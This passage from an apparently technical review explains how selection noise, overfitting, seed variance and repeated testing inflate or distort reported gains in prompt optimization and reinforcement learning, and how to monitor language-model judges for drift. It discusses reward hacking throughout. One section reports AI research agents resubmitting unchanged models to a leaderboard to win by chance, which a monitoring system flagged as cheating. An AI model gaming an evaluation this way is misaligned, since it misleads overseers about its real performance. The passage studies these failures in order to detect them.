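| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

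The gap in the Banking77 runs came from selection, but it could easily be mistaken for a sign of an exploited scorer. With 16 questions in the selection set, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy barely changed. The scorer only checked whether the model gave the correct label, and the gap shrank when the selection set grew. A scorer flaw that affected all questions would have persisted in the larger set.

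The other hypotheses had weaker support. Larger selection sets produced larger held-out gains on TREC, as predicted, but not detectably on GSM8K. An earlier exploratory study with three seeds had suggested that selection on 16 questions would lower accuracy on Banking77, by 5.4 points on average. In the main study, the loss was 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.7, and only four of the eight runs lost accuracy.

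The last two hypotheses concerned stricter rules for adopting a change. The first rule used pilot study results to estimate whether a measured gain was real. The second chose the best candidate on one half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, these rules finished 2.1 and 1.6 points below the basic rule, although neither overall difference was significant. The comparison had 80% power to detect a 3.2-point improvement from the pilot-based rule, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

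Requiring a significant result prevented most false gains, but it also rejected most real ones. With 16 questions, almost no change passed a McNemar test at the 5% level. On TREC, this reduced the held-out gain by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 points with the larger one, compared with the basic rule.

Stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang tested decisions one at a time on new questions. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the selection set may explain the difference. Once the program adopts an instruction that scored well by luck, later candidates have to beat its inflated score, which makes the basic rule stricter in effect. They call this lock-in. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes adopted in the first generation were too high by 9.1 points on average, compared with 5.2 points for changes adopted against an already selected instruction. The pattern fits lock-in,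 but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

For those first-generation changes, their model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, almost exactly the observed value. It fit individual settings less well. On Banking77, it predicted 7.0 points, but the observed average was 12.9, based on only four changes. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how large a selection gap might be than for correcting a particular score.

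### Better models and larger searches

Selection gaps also appeared when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 selection questions, the average reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 points (standard error 2.7). With 256 questions, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the held-out gain was 4.6. Hu and Tang added half of the eight seeds after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

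They also examined two widely available prompt optimizers. GEPA uses a model to examine an instruction's failures, revises the instruction, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's reported gain on TREC after 2,250 scored answers was 45.0 points, while its held-out gain was 18.5. On Banking77, the reported gain was 22.5 points and the held-out gain was 3.7.

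Using 256 validation questions nearly eliminated the overstatement but did not produce a detectably better instruction. GEPA used the same number of scored answers in both cases, so it could compare about 91 candidates with the smaller set but only 9 with the larger one. The extra search may have made up for the less reliable choices. A selection gap therefore shows that a reported gain is too large, but not that the search chose badly.

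For MIPROv2, which searches a nearly fixed pool of proposed instructions, the larger set did improve the choice on TREC, where the held-out gain was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77, the smaller set produced a reported gain of 5 points but a held-out loss of 1.6. These results concern the validation scores that the optimizers use internally. They do not imply that GEPA's published gains are inflated, because its developers report accuracy on separate test sets.

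The formula underestimated GEPA's large selection gaps, predicting 14.1 points for the 26.5-point gap on TREC. GEPA also uses the validation set to decide which candidates to develop further, so the final choice is only the last of many selections on those questions.

### How much 64 untouched questions can tell

A developer can remove the average bias by setting aside questions that play no part in selection. Hu and Tang scored only the original instruction and a late version on 64 such questions. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth as many as a run with 16 selection questions used to compare candidates.

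For those runs, the program's own estimates of its gains were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Estimates from the 64 untouched questions had an average bias of zero and a typical error of 5.7 points. The average true gain was only 6.2 points, so a single estimate could still miss a gain or make it look twice as large.

The paired formula gives about the same error. If 20% of answers change between the two instructions, the standard error on 64 questions is √(0.20/64), or 5.6 points. Detecting a 6-point gain with 80% power would take about 430 questions.

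Hu and Tang also tried correcting the reported gains without new questions, by shrinking each winner's lead according to an estimate of h². That removed most of the average bias across all runs, but the bias in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The correction uses differences between candidates, so it cannot detect luck they all share.

### Checkpoints chosen on 36 questions

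The same problem arises when a developer chooses among checkpoints of a training run. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. He initially chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two tests of factual knowledge. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower.

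A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 55.6% would get at least 24 of 36 questions right (66.7%) about 12% of the time. Among several equally good checkpoints, the chance that at least one scores that high is greater. Selection could therefore easily explain the fall on TriviaQA, and even more easily the smaller fall on Natural Questions.

But these figures are not enough to attribute the gap to selection, because the testing conditions may also have changed. Verma reports that the same model averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset. With samples that large, chance is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 8 points. The possible causes he lists are the choice of questions, the tool's description, the answer extraction method, the checkpoint files and the state of the search system. He has not determined which evaluation is correct.

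Verma therefore treats the model's absolute average as unsettled. He thinks the evidence does support ranking it best in its family, because it came first in both evaluations. The 7-to-11-point fall is calculated from only the first evaluation, so its exact size is also unsettled.

He recommends at least 500 questions for choosing checkpoints, because the 95% interval around a 50% score then extends only 4.4 points on either side. That interval applies to a model chosen before the test, but his first large evaluation compared 20 configurations. If 20 equally good models answered the same 500 questions, and for any two models exactly one was correct on 15% of the questions, the best score would still be about 2.3 points too high on average. A larger test reduces this winner's curse, but the winning score still needs a separate check.

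### Submitting the same model again

A program can also exploit the winner's curse without finding anything better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to develop training methods to reduce problems such as deception and compliance with harmful requests. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, trained small models and submitted them to a separate evaluator, and a leaderboard ranked the results.

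After the runs, a monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues did not report any of the flagged methods as their best result.

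If chance variation between evaluations is independent, the highest score from five submissions of the same model is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, even if the agent has found no weakness in the scorer. Averaging all scores for an unchanged model would remove the advantage of resubmitting it and make its score more accurate.

Ordinary search produces the same bias without any cheating. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result for each problem is too high because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, with independent errors, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors above their true score. Real differences among the methods reduce the overstatement. The bias also affects the comparison with human researchers, who submitted far fewer ideas and could not revise them after seeing a score.

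To check whether the improvements were real, Chen and colleagues kept two tests away from the agents: a held-out benchmark for each problem and Petri, an automated audit that simulates adversarial conversations. The top method on every leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. These scores were free of selection bias because the leaderboard had already determined the choice. The researchers then used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further testing, which made it a selection set and left Petri as the untouched test. The chosen methods outperformed the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length in the audit. The leaderboard gains are still inflated, but luck in choosing the methods cannot explain the audit results.

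### When selecting on noise causes real harm

So far, selection has mainly made results look better than they were, but it can also make a model worse. Hu and Tang analyze an extreme case in which every proposed change is equally harmful and the program draws new questions for each generation. It then adopts a change only when the measurement is wrong. Every adopted change reports a gain, and every one lowers true performance. The average loss per generation is

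size of the harm × probability of adopting a change

Suppose each change lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the program compares four of them on 16 questions. If the candidate-specific error is the same as before and the shared error is equally large, a normal approximation predicts that the program adopts a change in about 73% of generations. The adopted changes show an average measured gain of about 9 points. If these conditions persist, the model loses about 1.5 points per generation, or 15 points over ten generations. With 256 questions, the program would still adopt a harmful change about 45% of the time, because the most favorable of the four measurement errors is often larger than the 2-point loss.

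This is strong divergence, caused entirely by noise in an unbiased scorer. It is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high measurement also selects for the error in it. Unlike the overoptimization curve of Gao and colleagues, it can occur even if the scorer stays equally accurate as the model changes.

The result is consistent with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's normal case, where selecting for higher measurements keeps raising the expected goal. That improvement is relative to the average option, but a program that rewrites itself can also make no change. If the average proposal is harmful enough, the highest-scoring one can be better than average and still worse than the current version.

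Evidence of such harm in practice is limited. In the exploratory analysis of single decisions, Hu and Tang found that selecting on 16 new questions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to −0.03. The loss over whole runs on Banking77 did not replicate, and on TREC real early gains far outweighed later mistakes. Reusing the selection set may also have prevented some harmful changes through lock-in.

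### Scoring the chosen model again

A developer can separate a selection gap from an exploited scorer in two steps. The first is to test both the original and the chosen model on fresh questions of the same kind, using the same scorer. The second is to grade the answers to those questions with an independent measure, such as human experts or an exact check of correctness. If the two measures share a scale, then

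selection gap = reported gain − gain on fresh questions with the same scorer

scorer gap = gain on fresh questions with the same scorer − gain on the independent measure

If the reported gain is 12 points, the gain on fresh questions is 5, and the independent measure shows a gain of 1, then selection accounts for about 7 points of the difference and the scorer for about 4. The independent measure may also be flawed, so a scorer gap shows only that the two measures disagree. Finding out why requires reading the answers.

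In the 16-question Banking77 runs, the reported gain had already disappeared at the first step. But in Yang and colleagues' science experiment, the two judges still disagreed widely on prompts outside the training set, because the disagreement came from how the proxy judge graded the answers.

The fresh questions have to be new to the whole process. If the old questions also supplied the mistakes that the model read while writing its candidates, the first gap includes overfitting to those questions as well as lucky selection. The developer also has to choose the model before seeing the new scores, because testing ten finalists on the fresh set and keeping the best would bring back the winner's curse.

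Both gaps are subject to chance error. With 64 fresh questions and the typical error that Hu and Tang found, the 95% interval for the true gain extends about 11 points on either side of the estimate. A measured gain of 5 points would be compatible with anything from a 6-point loss to a 16-point gain, so the developer would need more fresh questions before deciding whether the chosen model had improved.

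## When held-out reward lags: hacking, ordinary overfitting or one unlucky seed

In reinforcement learning, the developer can apply the training reward to held-out prompts as well as to training prompts. If the reward rises more slowly on the held-out prompts, the model may be exploiting the reward, or it may have overfitted, learning things about the training prompts that don't carry over to new ones. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a plot in which such a lag counts as a sign of reward hacking.

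The study used GRPO to train three models on GSM8K's school math problems: Nemotron-Mini-4B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The study trained each model with groups of 4 responses per question and with groups of 16, using two random seeds per setting, and measured held-out reward every 100 steps. It reports neither the number of held-out GSM8K questions nor confidence intervals for the plot.

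### Held-out progress against training progress

Ghosh and colleagues describe the average reward R as approaching a plateau over t training steps:

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ the plateau and ω the speed of approach. They fit this curve separately to the training and held-out rewards, then convert each reward into a fraction of its expected rise:

progress = (R(t) − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀)

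Suppose the training reward started at 30%, has reached 60% and has a fitted plateau of 70%, so its progress is 0.75. If the held-out reward also started at 30%, has reached 45% and has a plateau of 60%, its progress is 0.5. On a plot of held-out progress against training progress, this point is below the diagonal. Ghosh and colleagues associate that region with hacking.

Their second measure, the coupling ratio, compares speeds. If a reward closes a constant fraction of its remaining distance at each step, −log(R∞ − R(t)) rises in a straight line with slope λ. They estimate λ for both rewards in a moving window covering 45% of the run, and divide:

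coupling ratio = λ held-out / |λ training|

A ratio near 1 counts as healthy, and a ratio falling toward 0 counts as hacking. The ratio becomes unusable late in training because the training reward has nearly stopped rising, which brings the denominator close to zero.

Both measures flagged the Nemotron and DeepSeek-7B runs with groups of 4. Their points lay well below the diagonal, and their ratios stayed below 1 throughout training. The healthiest run was the 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 16, whose ratio stayed near 1 for the middle 80% of training.

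### What a lag on this plot can mean

A ratio that stays below 1 is much weaker evidence than one that falls to 0. At a constant ratio of 0.6, the held-out reward rises more slowly but still reaches its plateau, as it might if the held-out questions were harder.

The result also depends heavily on the fitted plateau. In the example, a held-out plateau of 50% instead of 60% would raise held-out progress to 0.75 and put the point on the diagonal. The coupling ratio is just as sensitive. If the held-out reward rises from 45% to 50% over 100 steps, λ is about 0.0041 with a plateau of 60% and 0.0022 with a plateau of 70%. The higher plateau would lower a ratio of 1 to 0.55.

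With groups of 4, most of the held-out fits were poor, with R² between 0.55 and 0.69. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to too few evaluations to determine the curve's three constants. These fits also supply the starting value and plateau for the plot. An error in either one shifts the whole held-out curve, so a long run of points below the diagonal may come from a single error.

The plot can also hide a real split because it scales each reward from its starting value to its own plateau. If the training reward rises from 30% to 90% and the held-out reward rises from 30% to 35%, the points still lie on the diagonal as long as both rewards have covered the same fraction of their total change at each step. Even a held-out reward that falls from 50% to a plateau of 40% goes from 0 to 1 on this scale. A developer should therefore look at the unscaled rewards first.

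Other results count against hacking in the flagged DeepSeek run. On GSM-Plus, a separate set of 2,400 math problems, the model's accuracy rose from 25.6% to an average of 40.3% over the two seeds. Training with groups of 16 looked healthier on the plot but raised accuracy to only 30.8%. The flagged model may still have learned less than it could have, but its gains carried over to new problems.

### Scoring both kinds of prompt in both ways

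When a model exploits its reward, held-out reward doesn't necessarily lag, because the exploit may also work on held-out prompts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares training on a full set of prompts with training on a random 20% of them. When the reward came from checking answers, the smaller set raised training reward faster but lowered held-out reward, opening a large gap. When the reward came from a judge that the model could exploit, the gap widened only a little. In this comparison, a large lag in held-out reward was more typical of overfitting than of hacking.

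Exploits can carry over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which records the true reward alongside the proxy, models that learned to cheat also cheated on LeetCode programming problems. After reinforcement learning, the worst model cheated in 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests.

The developer can separate the explanations by applying both the training reward and the target measure to each set of prompts. The table gives invented scores for a model that started at 50% on all four measurements.

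| Cause | Reward, training prompts | Reward, held-out prompts | Target, training prompts | Target, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting with a sound reward | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Exploit that works on any prompt | 80% | 78% | 52% | 51% |
| Exploit that works only on training prompts | 80% | 52% | 52% | 51% |

The held-out reward lags in the top and bottom rows, and measuring the target on training prompts distinguishes them. An exploit could be limited to training prompts if, for example, only the training problems had weak test cases. The held-out reward barely lags in the middle row, even though that case most needs a new reward.

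In Ghosh and colleagues' runs, the reward and the target are nearly the same because both are based on the final answer. Separating them would require another measure, such as having a person check whether the reasoning supports the answer.

Held-out questions that are harder than the training questions can produce the same pattern as overfitting. The developer can test for this by comparing training and held-out questions that the original model answered correctly equally often. The timing of the lag can help rule out memorization. Ghosh and colleagues went through the training questions twice. A lag during the first pass can't come from memorizing the questions, because each one was new to the model when its answer was rewarded.

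Overfitting can also raise the training reward without lowering test accuracy. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that standard GRPO earned much higher training rewards than a variant that periodically discarded most of the weight changes, but had no matching advantage on the test set.

If the developer suspects a particular loophole, the most direct test is to close it and train again. A stricter answer checker should remove the lag if the old checker caused it. But the lag might also disappear in a rerun with the old checker, so the developer needs several runs with each.

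### Dividing by a small starting score

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, put proxy and target on one scale by dividing each by its starting value:

gap = proxy now / (|proxy at start| + ε) − target now / (|target at start| + ε)

Here ε is about 0.00000012 and prevents division by zero. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data at three levels of conservatism, which set how closely it had to stay to its original behavior. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models, with accuracy on GSM8K as the target. They conclude that more conservative initial training led to more reward hacking.

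Like the Regret Gap, this measure carries an error in early measurements through the rest of the run. Suppose accuracy truly rises from 10% to 15% while the proxy rises from 1.0 to 1.3. The correct gap is 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2. If the developer measures starting accuracy on only 20 questions, the gap depends mainly on luck, even if the later measurement is exact:

| Right answers at the start | Chance | Gap later in training |
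|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | about −1.3 million |
| 1 | 27% | −1.7 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 19% | +0.3 |
| 4 | 9% | +0.55 |

If the starting score is high by chance, the later gain looks too small, so the gap turns positive and suggests hacking even though the run is healthy. If the starting evaluation used 1,000 questions, the gap would usually fall between about −0.4 and −0.1.

In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million, which a rise in accuracy from zero to 36% would produce. By Sahoo and colleagues' definition, a negative gap means that the target has grown more than the proxy, each relative to its starting value, but they interpret the negative gaps as the proxy overestimating performance.

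This matters for their main result because they measure hacking by the area under the positive part of the gap. The areas were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the least to the most conservative run. If the least conservative run did start from a measured accuracy of zero, every later checkpoint with any correct answer had a very large negative gap and added nothing to the area. One unlucky measurement could therefore have made this run look the safest.

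Sahoo and colleagues report no repeat runs, and three unrelated values would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. They also drew the prompts for the later training from GSM8K's test set, so the accuracy scores may not be held-out measurements.

Dividing a reward-model score by its starting value is also a problem because such scores have no natural zero. A score that rises from 0.05 to 0.55 grows by a factor of 11. If we add 1 to every score, the answers rank the same, but the score now grows by a factor of only about 1.5. Subtracting the starting values on a common scale, as Wahi does, avoids both the arbitrary zero and the tiny denominator.

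### Seven runs in which hacking did not last

The LessWrong post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes attempts to produce hacking. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters played Wordle, in which a player has six guesses to find a secret word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The target score was higher for faster solutions, and the proxy was a reward for colored tiles. The author made the proxy progressively easier to exploit, and one version rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones.

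Seven GRPO runs failed to produce a final model with a higher proxy and a lower target. Some produced better players, including one that solved 68% of games, up from 57.5% for the starting model. The author then calculated how much a player could gain by collecting tiles instead of trying to solve the puzzle. With the average reward per turn, the advantage was only about 0.03 to 0.04. Summing the rewards over the whole game favored long games and, with the extra reward for yellow tiles, raised the advantage to about 1.2. Only the last two runs had this stronger incentive, and one of them had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

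The early failures therefore show little about whether GRPO finds profitable exploits. The later ones are more informative, but the author ran each setup only once. At the usual 5% level, one run without hacking can't rule out a hacking probability as high as 95%. Showing that the probability is below 10% would take 29 runs, all without hacking.

The final test also could not rule out a loss. In the run without the penalty, the target score fell from 0.297 to 0.278 on 200 games. If unsolved games score zero, the standard error of that change is at least 0.023, so the 95% interval is at least as wide as about −0.065 to +0.027. The measured proxy did not rise, but the test used the average reward per turn, while training used the sum.

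In the other run with the stronger incentive, hacking seemed to appear and then vanish. The average game length rose to 5.38 and then 6.00 turns between groups 60 and 80, and had fallen to 3.75 by group 100. The author takes the long games as a sign of tile collecting. But each training group was eight games on the same secret word, and all three averages equal a whole number of turns divided by eight, so each may come from a single group. If so, one or two hard words could explain the rise.

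The seven failures do not show that the proxy was safe. The author later trained the same starting model to imitate a scripted player that collected tiles before solving the puzzle. The proxy rose from 0.390 to 0.527 and the target fell from 0.245 to 0.207, although the model solved more games. The model could therefore learn the exploit, but GRPO had not converged on it. A failure with one model is also weak evidence about others, since in *Countdown-Code* only some models learned to hack.

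An earlier imitation model had also seemed to hack, as the target fell by 0.051. When the author repeated the training, the target changed by −0.002 and +0.002. The author blames the original result on a noisy test, but had not saved the first model's weights and so could not retest it. Because the new runs changed both the model and the test, they cannot show which one caused the difference.

### Noise in the test and variation between runs

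Testing one model repeatedly shows how noisy the test is, while training again with a new seed produces a different model. If a developer trains R models with the same settings and tests each on n fresh questions, the variance of their average score is

σ²_run / R + σ²_question / (R × n)

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs, and σ_question is the standard deviation of the result on a single question. The number of questions appears only in the right-hand term, so testing more questions cannot reduce the variation between runs. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) splits variance in the same way, with languages in place of training runs.

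For example, if true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points around 50%, the standard errors in points are:

| Questions per run | One run | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Four runs with 1,000 questions each give a more precise average than one run with unlimited questions. If all the runs answer the same questions, adding runs doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions, though that error largely cancels when the developer compares two training methods on them.

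Which variance matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to keep a particular checkpoint needs to know how good that model is, and testing it on more questions will help. An unlucky seed produces a model that really is worse, so to decide whether the reward needs repair, the developer needs to know whether other runs with the same reward also go wrong.

Small benchmarks are noisy even when the model does not change. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports evaluating nine models 20 times each, with scores on the 30-question AIME'24 varying by up to 15 points. Differences between training runs on such a test may therefore be only test noise. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs scored between 24.2% and 26.5% on AIME'24 with 16 answers per question. Randomness in the answers alone could explain that range. Averaged over six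 benchmarks, the same runs scored between 49.5% and 50.2%.

Variation between runs can also be far larger than the test noise. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' settings, Nemotron with groups of 16, two seeds averaged 20.3% on GSM-Plus with a standard deviation of 5.55 points, so the runs scored about 16.4% and 24.2%. With 2,400 questions, the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.2 points, so the two models almost certainly differ. Two runs are far too few to estimate the average for this setting, because the 95% interval extends about 50 points on either side.

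Other recent measurements differ widely:

| Source | Training | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) | Reinforcement learning on code, 32 billion parameters | Standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less |
| Same source | The same, 7 billion parameters | Standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *PRIOR* (2026) | GRPO from two different starting models | Standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points |
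| *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) | GRPO, three kinds of task | Standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) | Fine-tuning, 35 billion parameters | Two runs near 76%, one at 68.7% |

All of these estimates come from three seeds per setting, so they are very uncertain, and a developer can't safely apply them to a different setup. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1 point from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 points.

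In *Never Stop Thinking*, the best of three seeds scored 75% to 78% when retested on a larger set of 448 tasks. The larger test makes luck with the questions a less likely explanation for that model's score, but it does not show how another seed would score. The paper therefore reports the average over seeds for its main comparison.

A result can be significant within every run and still not hold for the training method across seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. The effect was significant in each run, but for one reward it changed sign between seeds. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a new method's single-attempt accuracy was 1.0 point higher than GRPO's with the main seed, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with the other two. Its advantage with 256 attempts was more stable, at 4.4, 3.4 and 2.3 points.

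Using the same seeds for both methods may cancel some of the variation. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) did this with three seeds and found gains over GRPO of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These gains vary less than expected for independent runs, given the two methods' separate standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points.

Heineman and colleagues estimate variation between runs by averaging each run's scores over its last few checkpoints and then taking the standard deviation across runs. The result still contains some test noise, whose variance the developer can subtract.

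Performance can also decline under one seed and not another. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports two GRPO runs on GSM8K that used the same settings and a model of about 1 billion parameters. One peaked at 55.3% at step 150 of 200 and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other reached its highest score, 53.6%, at the last step. Because the decline is small and appeared in only one of the two runs, a developer would need a paired test of the step-150 and final checkpoints to know whether the first model got worse, and more seeds to know whether the reward was responsible. A developer who saw only the declining run might blame the reward without that evidence.

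## A judge that changed, and the cost of testing at every step

A developer who tests every checkpoint of a run makes many comparisons, and each one can raise a false alarm. If a language model grades the answers, its provider may also change it partway through the run without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses both problems in products already in use, where a language model judge scores the responses and a falling average score alerts the team.

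### How false alarms accumulate

Each repeat of a 5% test on a growing set of data adds to the chance of a false alarm. Medical researchers have long had this problem, because they look at results before a trial ends. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance that at least one of several equally spaced 5% tests finds a difference between two equally good treatments, and the stricter level that would keep the overall chance at 5%:

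| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm with 5% tests | Level needed for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |

Ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Pocock's figure is lower because each test reuses the earlier data, but it keeps rising as tests are added. A difference due to chance keeps fluctuating relative to its standard error, so with unlimited tests it is certain to exceed 1.96 standard errors eventually.

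The stricter levels work if the researcher decides in advance how many tests to run. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock analyzed as if it had five planned tests, the last P value was below 0.05 but above the required 0.0158, so he called the result inconclusive. A developer often can't fix the number of tests, because a promising run may continue longer than planned and a worrying one may get extra checks.

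According to Li's preprint, the industry's default practice is to run a 5% test on a rolling window of recent scores after every new score. Li found that this raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, and on 67% in a second dataset. When the judge changed, 16 of 60 alarms in the first dataset came before the change. These rates are higher than Pocock's for a similar number of tests, probably because a rolling window discards old data, so windows far apart are nearly independent.

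### Betting against "no change"

A different kind of test, which works like a series of bets, stays valid no matter how often the developer checks the results. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each observation, bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. If something has changed and the bets are in the right direction, the wealth tends to multiply.

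Suppose a judge disagrees with human labels on 20% of a fixed set of answers. The monitor has the judge score a randomly chosen answer from the set again, and multiplies its wealth by

factor = 1 + λ(x − 0.2)

where x is 1 if the judge disagrees with the human label and 0 if it agrees. The size of the bet, λ, can depend on earlier results but not on x. With λ = 1, the factor is 1.8 for a disagreement and 0.8 for an agreement. If the judge hasn't changed, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Here is a sequence in which it disagrees seven times out of ten:

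| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wealth | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 31.3 |

For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which happens here at the tenth observation. The general rule is Ville's inequality. If nothing has changed,

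P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Stopping early cannot make fair bets profitable, so the average wealth is still at most 1. Wealth never falls below zero, so if it reaches 20 with probability p, the average is at least 20p. So p is at most 1/20. This bound holds for any number of observations, which is why statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. They call the record of wealth an e-process.

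Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, applied this kind of guarantee to A/B tests that companies monitor continuously. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checks it in simulated surveys with no true effect, testing after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid tests kept the false positive rate below 5%.

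The price of this protection is slower detection. In the sequence above, an ordinary one-sided test would have been significant at the fourth observation, since three or more disagreements in four have a probability of only 2.7% if nothing has changed. For a betting test, the typical wait is about

log(1/α) / g

where g is the average logarithm of the factor, as Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) explain in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. If the judge's disagreement rate rises from 20% to 50%, g is 0.18 and the wait is about 16 observations. If it rises only to 30%, the same bet takes about 150, and even the best bet for that rate takes about 106.

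A long quiet period before a change can delay the alarm further. After 50 observations with the expected 10 disagreements, the wealth in the example has shrunk to about 0.05, and after a later change it must first recover that loss. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) reduces the problem by starting a new bet at every step, with a stake of 1/(t(t + 1)) for the bet that starts at step t. A bet that starts at step 1,000 must grow about 20-million-fold to raise an alarm alone, but because growth is exponential, this takes about 92 observations at the rate of 0.18.

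A monitor with a guarantee also isn't necessarily the best one for a particular stream. In Farran's 10,000 simulated streams, the betting monitor had a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. ADWIN, a detector with no guarantee over the whole stream, had a rate of 0.9% and detected an abrupt change after an average of 27 observations, compared with 77 for the betting monitor. But the Page–Hinkley detector, which adds up deviations from the running average, raised a false alarm on 99.6% of the streams with its default settings. Without a guarantee, the developer has to find out by experiment which of these results to expect.

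### When the judge itself changes

Even a valid alarm doesn't show what changed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing a judge can change the scores even when the responses stay the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five version updates tested changed how severely the judge graded essays, with some making it harsher and others more lenient. Providers may not announce such updates. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes an undocumented update that changed a GPT model's accuracy on a prediction task within a day, although that model was not acting as a judge.

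To tell a changed judge from a worse product, Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with human labels. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one of these answers again, and the monitor compares the gap between its score and the human label with the average gap at the start. Because the answers and their labels stay fixed, only a change in the judge can affect this gap.

The monitor runs two betting tests in parallel. The main test checks whether the quality of new responses has dropped. A cheap judge scores all of them, and a stronger judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. The anchor test checks whether the stronger judge has become harsher or more lenient. Each test has its own false-alarm limit of 10%.

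A harsher judge can set off both tests, and the main test may react first. The monitor therefore waits for a set number of further responses, the guard window, before it attributes a drop to the product. There are three verdicts:

- "None" if neither test raises an alarm.
- "Judge" if the anchor test raises an alarm, either before the main test or within the guard window after it.
- "System" if the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test doesn't do so by the end of the guard window.

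If the product gets worse at the same time as the judge changes, the intended verdict is still "judge", because the main test relies on a judge that the developer can no longer trust. The developer then has to measure the product again. In a training run, one version of the judge could grade saved answers from both the baseline and the current checkpoint.

### How well the anchors worked

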